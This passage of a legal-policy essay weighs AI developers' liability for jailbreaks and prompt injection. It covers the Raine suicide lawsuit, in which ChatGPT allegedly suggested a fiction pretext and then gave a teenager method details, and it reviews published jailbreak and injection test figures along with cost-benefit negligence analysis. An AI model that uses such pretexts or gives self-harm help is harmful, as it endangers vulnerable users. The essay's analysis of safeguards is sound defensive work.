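Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards for minors.

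The case includes an alleged jailbreak, though a very simple one. In March 2025, after Adam asked about methods of suicide, ChatGPT told him it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. When he then asked a more specific question, ChatGPT resisted at first and referred him to crisis services, but it answered after he said he was building a character.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT taught their son, Adam, how to get past its own safeguards. If the complaint describes the exchange accurately, Adam needed no technical skill or help from a web forum, only one sentence that ChatGPT had suggested and did not verify. That would make ChatGPT a strong example of an easily jailbroken model.

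Their complaint also addresses what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16. On these figures, even if OpenAI had stepped in only when confidence exceeded 90 percent, to avoid bothering users who were in no danger, it would have had 23 opportunities.

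According to the complaint, OpenAI had also loosened its rules. In 2022 it told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024 it published new instructions for the model to offer support and crisis resources but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. OpenAI still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. It could reasonably argue that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person more alone, but that argument doesn't explain why the model would answer detailed questions about methods.

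But the complaint does not depend on the jailbreak. It describes many harmful answers that Adam received without any pretense, sometimes with no warning. A jury could find that ChatGPT was defective because of those answers without deciding whether its safeguards were too easy to bypass. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, one of the family's theories is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

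### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

In a response filed in November 2025 and quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blamed any injury, at least in part, on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, OpenAI relied on terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for self-harm.

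The company also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

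The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because the family must show that ChatGPT made a difference. California's Supreme Court has also been cautious about blaming one party for another's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), it refused to require church counsellors who were not therapists to refer a suicidal 24-year-old man to professional help. The Raines can answer that they accuse OpenAI of something worse than failing to refer their son, because ChatGPT allegedly gave him practical help.

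The hundred or more referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that the safeguards often worked and that the system repeatedly detected a boy in danger but continued the conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the original complaint alleged that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations and already used it to stop requests for copyrighted material. If that is correct, the company could hardly say that it had no means of intervening.

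No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments as of early December 2026. The latest significant order in the case seems to be a procedural one from February 3, 2026, when Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with similar lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that there were 12 of them and that Murphy paused them all until the court system assigned a trial judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the cases, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

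### Whether terms of service protect the company

A rule against jailbreaking protects a company least against people who never agreed to it. The teacher didn't sign a contract with the chatbot company, so she didn't give up any rights. The FTC isn't bound by a company's terms either. It can consider them when deciding whether users could have avoided an injury, but long terms that few people read do little to warn users.

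The terms are more useful against an adult who broke the rule, because the company can point to both the terms and the person's behaviour. But the company may still be liable. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury reduces the damages by the user's share of the blame. If the jury valued the loss at $10 million and put 20 percent of the blame on the user, the company could still owe $8 million.

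The terms make it difficult to call a jailbreak unforeseeable. In its *Education terms*, for example, OpenAI tells users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A company writes a rule like that because it expects some people to try. In its February 2025 instructions to its models, which the Raines reproduce, OpenAI also warned against giving out disallowed content in disguised form, such as in code or another language. Claiming to write a story is a different trick, but the warning shows that the company was thinking about evasion.

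A company that enforces its terms of use by detecting repeated jailbreaks and suspending the accounts can cite those terms as evidence of reasonable care. But if its software flags a user hundreds of times and the company does nothing, the same terms suggest that it knew what it should have stopped.

### Whether minors change the answer

The misuse defence is much weaker against a child. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, so a company can't rely on a teenager's acceptance of its terms as it could on an adult's. Courts assessing a teenager's share of the blame normally compare the teenager with a reasonably careful person of the same age, not with an adult. Fifteen-year-olds test limits, so protections for teenagers are of little use if they work only when no teenager tries to get past them.

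Requiring a parent's permission doesn't solve the problem unless the company checks for it. OpenAI can say that Adam Raine should not have used ChatGPT without permission, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI's system had recorded his age. The Raines also criticise the parental controls OpenAI announced after they sued, citing a reporter who got past the controls within minutes.

Even when the injured user is a minor, the parents still have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the injury, and a company that didn't know the user's age can argue that it treated the user as the adult they claimed to be. The parents' case is harder if the child used a false birth date to access an adult-only product than if the company invites teenagers to use it.

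A newer lawsuit does not raise the question of circumvention. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced that it was suing OpenAI over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, and that it expected the case to join the California group. The complaint says ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient and that the chatbot led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that account is accurate, he did not bypass any safeguards, and OpenAI would have to argue that simply talking to ChatGPT was misuse.

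## How well jailbreaks can be prevented, and at what cost

A company accused of selling an easily jailbroken chatbot will probably call an expert to testify that every model can be jailbroken. The FTC's expert can agree and still point out that specialists need days to jailbreak some models, while anyone can jailbreak others by pasting in a copied paragraph. Published tests support both experts, but many of the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

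### How testers measure resistance

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests it fulfils under a stated attack and amount of effort. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no filters. The attack success rate was about 14 percent on one set of jailbreak attempts and 86 percent on another set, which was tested on a newer version of the model.

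Many questions in the first set had apparently been changed so much that even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful enough answer only 16 percent of the time. The grading was also stricter. The newer version was therefore not six times worse, though a company could truthfully publish either number.

Testers also decide how openly malicious the requests are. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sent 30 plainly malicious hacking requests to an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws and didn't state a malicious purpose.

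Jailbreaking can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It answered 74 percent correctly without a jailbreak, 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32 percent under another. A loss like that could make instructions for a weapon useless, but it would hardly matter for a fake bank message, which much weaker models can write.

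Some testers count the hours that skilled people need to find a jailbreak. This is more informative about who could find one, but the estimates are rough. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on their main test, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They also paid participants for reaching half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, which gave them little reason to look for anything better. The hours also measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak for the first time, and once the finder posts it on a forum, the next person needs about a minute to use it.

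Jailbreaks also differ in how widely they work. Anthropic's researchers focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need reliable answers about nearly all of them. In their 2025 test, nine of the 113 reports participants submitted contained fairly detailed answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions, but none counted as a universal jailbreak. That standard makes sense for weapons, but the fifteen-year-old with the dangerous diet only needs a jailbreak that works for diets, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is little evidence that the chatbot is safe for teenagers.

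Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with other companies, tries to combine several of these measures. It runs from 0 to 4, and each step is supposed to be several times as serious as the last. The score depends first on whether the jailbreak gives an attacker more than existing tools do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in 2021. The jailbreak is serious if no other tool can find the flaw yet, but the same finding scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

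### Differences between companies

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports the largest published gap between models in resisting jailbreaks. CAISI used a common jailbreak to send openly malicious requests to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and to several American models. DeepSeek's most secure model fulfilled 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

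CAISI has a stake in the competition between the United States and China. In the same release, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But outside researchers later got similar results with a newer DeepSeek model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published in May by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards between 98 and 100 percent of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one.

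That last finding is the most useful one for an enforcer because a developer can check whether an old public jailbreak still works by pasting it into the model, while finding an unknown one may take skill and luck. DeepSeek either didn't check or released the model knowing that old jailbreaks still worked.

The gap is not simply between American and Chinese companies, and a model can resist one kind of misuse fairly well but another poorly. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on agents based on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models available only through their developers. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

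The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws on two years of testing the most advanced models. According to techUK, a trade association, the institute also found that protection varied substantially between developers and between types of misuse. UKTN (2025) reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, but that every system it tested was still vulnerable in some way.

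A defendant would quote the end of that sentence, and an enforcer would quote the beginning. I think the enforcer has the stronger argument on whether companies can do something about jailbreaks, since a fortyfold increase would be hard to explain if safeguards made no difference. But the comparison doesn't show what the improvement cost or whether a smaller company could afford it.

### What filters can do

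Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on performance and cost, which cover input and output filters it calls constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. On chemical weapons, for example, it allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping someone obtain restricted ones. They had a model write thousands of sample requests and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects, varied the wording and language, and trained the filters on the results.

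They first tested a prototype on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people made a serious attempt and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product.

The improved version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a new set of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86 percent to under 5 percent. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without filters, and it added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

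Anyone citing this work in court should distinguish between the two versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the small increase in refusals was measured on the improved version, which they never attacked. A company that advertised both figures together would wrongly imply that they came from testing the same product.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later tested the older design and found weaknesses. People discovered four jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each, that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The researchers then made three main changes. A filter now reads the answer together with the request, so it can recognise a harmless-looking answer that is harmful in context. A first check that needs little computation screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to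 a filter that needs more. This first check uses internal calculations the main model has already done, so it adds almost no extra computation.

| Version | Result when people attacked it | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | No universal jailbreak in about 4,700 hours | About 44% | Higher than the improved version's |
| Improved 2025 version | No comparable test | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 23.7% on top of the model's |
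| Older design, retested for the 2026 paper | Four jailbreaks that answered every question | 0.073% | The baseline for the next row |
| 2026 version | No such jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% | 3.5% of the retested design's |

The new filters cost 3.5 percent as much as the older ones. If the older filters added about 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the new ones would add less than 1 percent.

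The paper has better evidence that the new filters are cheap than that they are stronger. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks of the older design in about 695,000 attempts, and one of the 2026 version in about 198,000. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new filters are probably better, but the FTC could rely more on their low cost, because a company that leaves out a filter will usually have to argue that it costs too much.

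Human testers didn't find a universal jailbreak in the new system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some in an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic built and tested all these systems itself, though government testers also attacked various versions. Its figures are good evidence of what a well-funded developer can do, but weaker evidence of what every chatbot seller can do.

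### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one request in 2,000, or 5,000 a day at ten million daily requests, though some of those refusals are correct. Refusals are also spread unevenly. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger increase in false alarms on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher might be refused every week while most people never are.

Filters against hacking inconvenience users more, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. A programmer looking for flaws in code may own it or may be planning to break into it. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic says it deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger than for any earlier model.

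The site Tech Jacks Solutions reported Anthropic's early estimate that the filters acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the figure can't be compared directly with one request in 2,000, but it suggests a far heavier burden. But Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that reduced its help with building rival advanced models. Within two days the company made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the filters. Hidden safeguards are harder for attackers to study, but honest users can't tell when a safeguard has made an answer worse.

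### The testing of Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains evidence that both sides of a lawsuit could use. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of its own model with little refusal training, then tested whether it could get other models to carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5.

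Anthropic sold all three models, so the difference can't come from one company having better engineers than another. Anthropic chose much stronger safeguards for Fable 5, which was built on a model far better at hacking. That priority seems sensible, but it also means that a high attack success rate can reflect a company's decision about what to protect, and an enforcer can ask why the company made it.

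Outside testers mostly struggled to find jailbreaks. In a public bug bounty, people made roughly 100,000 attempts on very similar safeguards, which Anthropic estimated took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. One security company needed five days to adapt a single method to the launch version. But bounty participants could not run large automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as real attackers might.

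UK AISI had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They warned against using these interim results from a short test to compare Fable 5 with other models.

So it would be roughly true for Anthropic to say that expert bounty hunters had failed for 1,000 hours, and for a critic to say that government testers had succeeded in an afternoon. The bounty hunters were trying to get complete hacking tasks from the model, which is much harder than getting answers to single questions. Anthropic had written that it didn't expect its safeguards to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

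Attacks continued after the release on June 9. Someone soon announced a jailbreak, which Anthropic said was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon's report came next, followed by the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. In under three weeks, and without retraining the main model, Anthropic closed the specific gap with a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. This makes it harder for a competitor to argue that nobody can fix a reported jailbreak quickly.

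Anthropic said that by June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that all the known jailbreaks were minor because they only unlocked things inside the safety margin. But Anthropic was partly assessing its own work, since it decides how wide the margin is and which jailbreaks fall inside it. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view carries some weight because it belongs to the department that had imposed the export controls.

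An outside study that month, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), was more reserved. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most automated attacks, but that overall averages understated the remaining weaknesses. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public, again with additional safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

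### Ordinary harms get less protection

Most of these figures concern weapons and cyberattacks, but the retired teacher lost her savings to a fake message from her bank. Anthropic says its hacking filters for Fable 5 are not meant to catch fraud and scams. Separate filters may cover some of what those filters leave out, but the hacking results don't show how well Fable 5 would resist a scammer.

A flat refusal may be the wrong response in a conversation about mental health. Anthropic had a simulated user try to steer long conversations about suicide and self-harm in a harmful direction, and graded whether Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout. It did so in 58 percent of conversations when testers used the interface for software developers, and in 96 percent with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app.

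The sample was small, and the first figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. But the improvement is too large to attribute to chance, and adding written instructions is about the cheapest safeguard available. The instructions also made the model slightly more cautious. It refused 0.45 percent of harmless questions on the subject in the app and none through the developers' interface.

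A business that builds its own chatbot on Fable 5 doesn't automatically get those instructions, although Anthropic encourages developers to add similar ones. If that chatbot gave a suicidal user dangerous answers, tests of Anthropic's own app would be little evidence of how safe the chatbot was. An expert would have to test the chatbot itself, with the same instructions and filters the user encountered.

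### Prompt injection

OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. CAISI considers it a growing risk as people let AI agents read emails, websites and other outside material. The danger is greatest when an agent can both see private data and send information to others, like the assistant that forwarded its user's bank statements.

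Companies can still greatly reduce the risk. The testing company Gray Swan tested Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, with hidden instructions. A single attempt succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one worked rose to 4.8 percent, about half the figure for Opus 4.8. An attacker who puts instructions on a public web page may get far more than 100 attempts, because every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another one.

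Anthropic ran a harder test on agents that use a web browser, with attacks that professional testers had prepared. Each attack got ten tries in each of 129 situations:

| Safeguards on Mythos 5 | Successful attempts | Situations with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None outside the model | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Those in use at the time | 6.5% | 25 of 129 |
| An updated set | 0% | 0 of 129 |

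The result in the middle row depends on what testers count, since the success rate was 6.5 percent but attacks worked at least once in nearly a fifth of the situations. The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because if attacks could work in 2 percent of such situations, testers would still see no successes in 129 situations about 7 percent of the time. Anthropic had also developed the update after seeing its earlier safeguards fail on this test, so new attacks might succeed more often.

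When Anthropic published these figures, it had not yet added the updated safeguards to its products but planned to. An enforcer investigating a theft that happened before the update would want to know how long a better defence had been available and why customers didn't have it yet. The company may have good reasons for the delay, such as checking that the update doesn't disrupt legitimate work.

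A company can also use defences that don't depend on recognising the attack. It can require the user's approval before an assistant sends bank statements to a new address, or let the assistant read email but not send it. These measures inconvenience users and make the assistant less useful, but they still work when an attack has fooled the model. Even though prompt injection is unsolved, companies therefore have little justification for letting an agent send anything to anyone.

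### What the impossibility results prove

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that filters can ever be perfect. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, input and output filters face serious computational barriers. Roughly, for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

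The result depends on two conditions. The first is that the cryptographic assumptions hold, meaning that certain mathematical problems take an impractical amount of computing to solve. Most experts believe this, and everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions, so a court would have little reason to reject them. The second, more restrictive condition is that the filter has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not to what happens inside it. Anthropic's 2026 system does use information from inside the model, at least in its first check, so the result doesn't directly cover it. Even so, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

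A defendant could properly use the theorem against an order to block every jailbreak, because it suggests that no company could comply. It is much less useful for defending a particular weak product, because it shows that undetectable prompts exist, not that ordinary people can find them. A jailbreak posted on a public forum is detectable. Suppose 10,000 people each try one forbidden request with a common jailbreak. At the rates CAISI measured in 2025, about 9,400 would succeed with the DeepSeek model and about 800 with the American ones. Neither result is perfect, but the theorem does not explain the difference between them.

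It also leaves out monitoring and account suspensions, which can stop a scammer after the filters have failed.

### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters and undo its refusal training, which removes most of these defences. The developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

CAISI treats its jailbreak tests of open-weight models as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse them, because users can also remove the models' refusal training. GLM-5.2 did fairly well against public jailbreaks, but that result applies only to users who leave this training in place. In a later evaluation, CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model more capable than GLM-5.2, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

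People can use an open-weight model through the developer's online service or download it and run it themselves, and testers need to say which they examined. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the developer's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can filter requests just as Anthropic does. If a teenager is harmed while using that website, the company can't excuse a missing filter by saying that others could download the model and remove one.

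Free models do help defendants in another way. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. If open-weight models are only about six months behind, a filter on a leading model may only delay a determined criminal. It may not delay scam messages at all, since a model doesn't have to be very advanced to imitate a bank. The fifteen-year-old is less likely to download a model and strip out its safeguards, and will probably use the chatbot already on their phone.

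## Where imperfect safeguards become unreasonable ones

Someone can probably jailbreak every chatbot on the market, so a court that treated each successful jailbreak as proof of poor security would have to fault the whole industry. But safeguards would become optional if courts excused every jailbreak because no defence is perfect. Unfairness law and negligence law are both meant to avoid these extremes by comparing the burden of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent.

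### The cost-benefit test and the Hand formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

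Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Hand thought no general rule could settle when an attendant must be aboard, because the answer depends on the probability (P) that the barge will break away, the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if

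B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He considered that the harbour was crowded, that wartime crews worked in haste, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

A safeguard rarely removes a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between its burden and how much it reduces the expected loss. A filter that costs $1 million a year and cuts expected losses from $5 million to $4.5 million is not worth adding, even though $1 million is much less than $5 million.

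The unfairness test in Section 5 is similar, but the FTC can count only injuries that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. In its 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that it would not find a practice unfair unless it was "injurious in its net effects". Over-refusals therefore count against a safeguard under both tests. Some delay a user only by the few seconds it takes to reword a question, but others are more serious, as when a nurse urgently needs to know which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Some users also stop asking, and a company's refusal statistics don't include the lawful uses lost that way.

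### An invented case: the one-message jailbreak

In this invented case, a consumer chatbot handles 10 million requests a day. In January someone posts a single message that jailbreaks it, and in February a researcher sends the company a copy. The message still works in September. Investigators compare the company's logs with bank reports and calculate that scams written with the jailbreak cost consumers $10 million a year.

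The company could add a fraud filter that costs $1.5 million a year to run. The filter would block scams responsible for 60 percent of the losses, but half of the blocked scammers would switch to another tool, so it would prevent $3 million in losses. It would also wrongly refuse 0.05 percent of all requests, or about 1.8 million a year. If each wrongful refusal costs a user 50 cents in wasted time, that adds $0.9 million. The total burden would be $2.4 million, which is $0.6 million less than the losses prevented, so leaving out the filter is unreasonable, but only narrowly.

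| Assumption | Figure used | Figure at which the result reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly losses from the scams | $10 million | About $8 million |
| Blocked scammers who switch to another tool | 50% | About 60% |
| Requests wrongly refused | 0.05% | About 0.08% |
| Cost of each wrongful refusal | $0.50 | About $0.82 |
| Yearly cost of running the filter | $1.5 million | About $2.1 million |

The refusal rate matters most in practice, because a small change in it affects so many people. Anthropic's 2025 weapons filters refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A fraud filter with that rate would cost this company's users $6.9 million a year, so the company could easily defend leaving it out. Anthropic's 2026 filters refused only 0.05 percent. Rejecting a filter could therefore become unreasonable within a year if its successor refuses much less ordinary traffic.

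The FTC also has to prove its case, and with margins this narrow it might fail. It would have a stronger case if it faulted the company for not taking a much cheaper step, which is to block the posted jailbreak message for perhaps $50,000 a year. Hardly any honest users would be affected, since nobody types a whole jailbreak by accident. Most scammers would reword the message, so suppose the block stops only those responsible for 15 percent of the losses, and half of them switch to other tools. The block would still save consumers $750,000 a year, fifteen times its cost. About 97 percent of the blocked scammers would have to switch before the cost exceeded the savings.

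The company's months of delay also look bad on these figures, because each month without the block costs consumers $62,500, more than the block would cost for a whole year. The company can't argue that the danger was still speculative after February. Hand noted that a barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens, and a published jailbreak similarly raises the probability of harm.

### An invented case: the model that only experts can jailbreak

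The second hypothetical company sells one of the most capable models available. It already filters requests, monitors accounts and pays people who report jailbreaks. Experts need about 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and nobody has published one. A stricter filter would double that time.

The stricter filter would cost $8 million a year to run and would wrongly refuse another 0.1 percent of 10 million daily requests. Most of the users are professionals, so each wrongful refusal costs $2, or $7.3 million a year. The total burden is $15.3 million a year. Skilled criminals who find their own jailbreaks cost consumers $10 million a year. The filter would block the source of 30 percent of those losses, but half of the blocked criminals would find another tool, so it would save consumers $1.5 million. Because that is less than the burden, the company can reasonably leave the filter out.

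This result holds under modest changes to any one figure, but a few developments could reverse it. For example, if someone posted a jailbreak publicly, the company would be in the same position as the first company and would have to block that method promptly.

The filter could also become cheaper. If engineers cut its running cost to 3.5 percent of the original figure, as Anthropic did between two generations of its own filters, and reduced the extra wrongful refusals to 0.01 percent, the burden would fall to about $1 million and the company would have to add the filter.

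The hardest assumption to check is the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses a jailbreak to cause $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the filter prevented 15 percent of that loss, as with ordinary losses, it would save $16.5 million a year across both kinds of loss, and leaving it out would be unreasonable. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, the filter would save only $9 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. Nobody can measure such a probability accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

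Negligence law lets a plaintiff argue about small chances of enormous losses. But the FTC might have to leave such a catastrophe out of its calculation altogether, given the Eleventh Circuit's doubts about unlikely injuries.

Two years after the barge case, Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* that only the burden of taking care can ever be estimated as a number, and often not even that. In practice, the formula will probably decide cases like the first company's cheap block, where even badly wrong estimates would not change the answer. Strict liability of the kind Krook proposes would avoid the problem, because a developer's care would not matter, but neither Section 5 nor negligence law works that way.

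### Industry custom

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. A weather station had broadcast warnings by radio, and four other tows had taken shelter. The masters of the two tugs had only their personal radios, which were not working.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though most tug companies did not supply them at the time. He accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts decide what care requires, and for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and one company did supply them. The master of one tug admitted that he would have taken shelter if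 he had heard the evening forecast.

An AI company that matches its competitors' safeguards has some evidence of care, but not a complete defence. Washington's Supreme Court took this principle unusually far in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), when it held eye doctors negligent for not giving a younger patient a simple glaucoma test, though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. A judge could similarly decide that every chatbot company should block jailbreaks already posted on public forums, even if none of them did.

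Industry custom helps a plaintiff more when several competitors already block a public jailbreak and the defendant does not. But a filter burdens customers more than a radio did, because it refuses some of their requests, while carrying a radio took nothing away from the tugs' customers. A company that sells to security researchers may have good reasons to refuse less than one that sells to schools.

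The industry may also have no single custom against which to judge a company's safeguards. Companies release different kinds of models, defend them against different dangers, and keep much of what they do secret. The FTC can demand internal records from several companies, but comparing their practices would be slow and expensive for an injured person's lawyer.

### What NIST and OWASP guidance adds

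Guidance from technical bodies can fill part of this gap. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and lets organisations decide how much risk to accept. Musser and colleagues complained that year that official guidance on AI security was vague and did not discuss suitable countermeasures. They wanted the government to write standards and also provide facilities for testing models, or enable others to audit them.

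Later guidance is more specific. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests having testers attack a model to see how well it resists threats such as prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and it treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It recommends measures such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, giving the model no more access than it needs, and having a person approve risky actions.

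The FTC could use this material to show that a company should have known about jailbreaks and the usual defences. An assistant that can email bank statements to strangers without asking its user would be hard to reconcile with OWASP's list. A defendant would point out that OWASP also doubts whether a foolproof defence exists.

Neither body specifies how many jailbreaks a reasonable company may let through, so their guidance can't settle most of the argument about the two invented companies. It also doesn't bind judges. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" in negligence cases. A company could therefore lose despite following all of OWASP's advice, or win after replacing some of it with something better.

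### Whether a developer had fair notice

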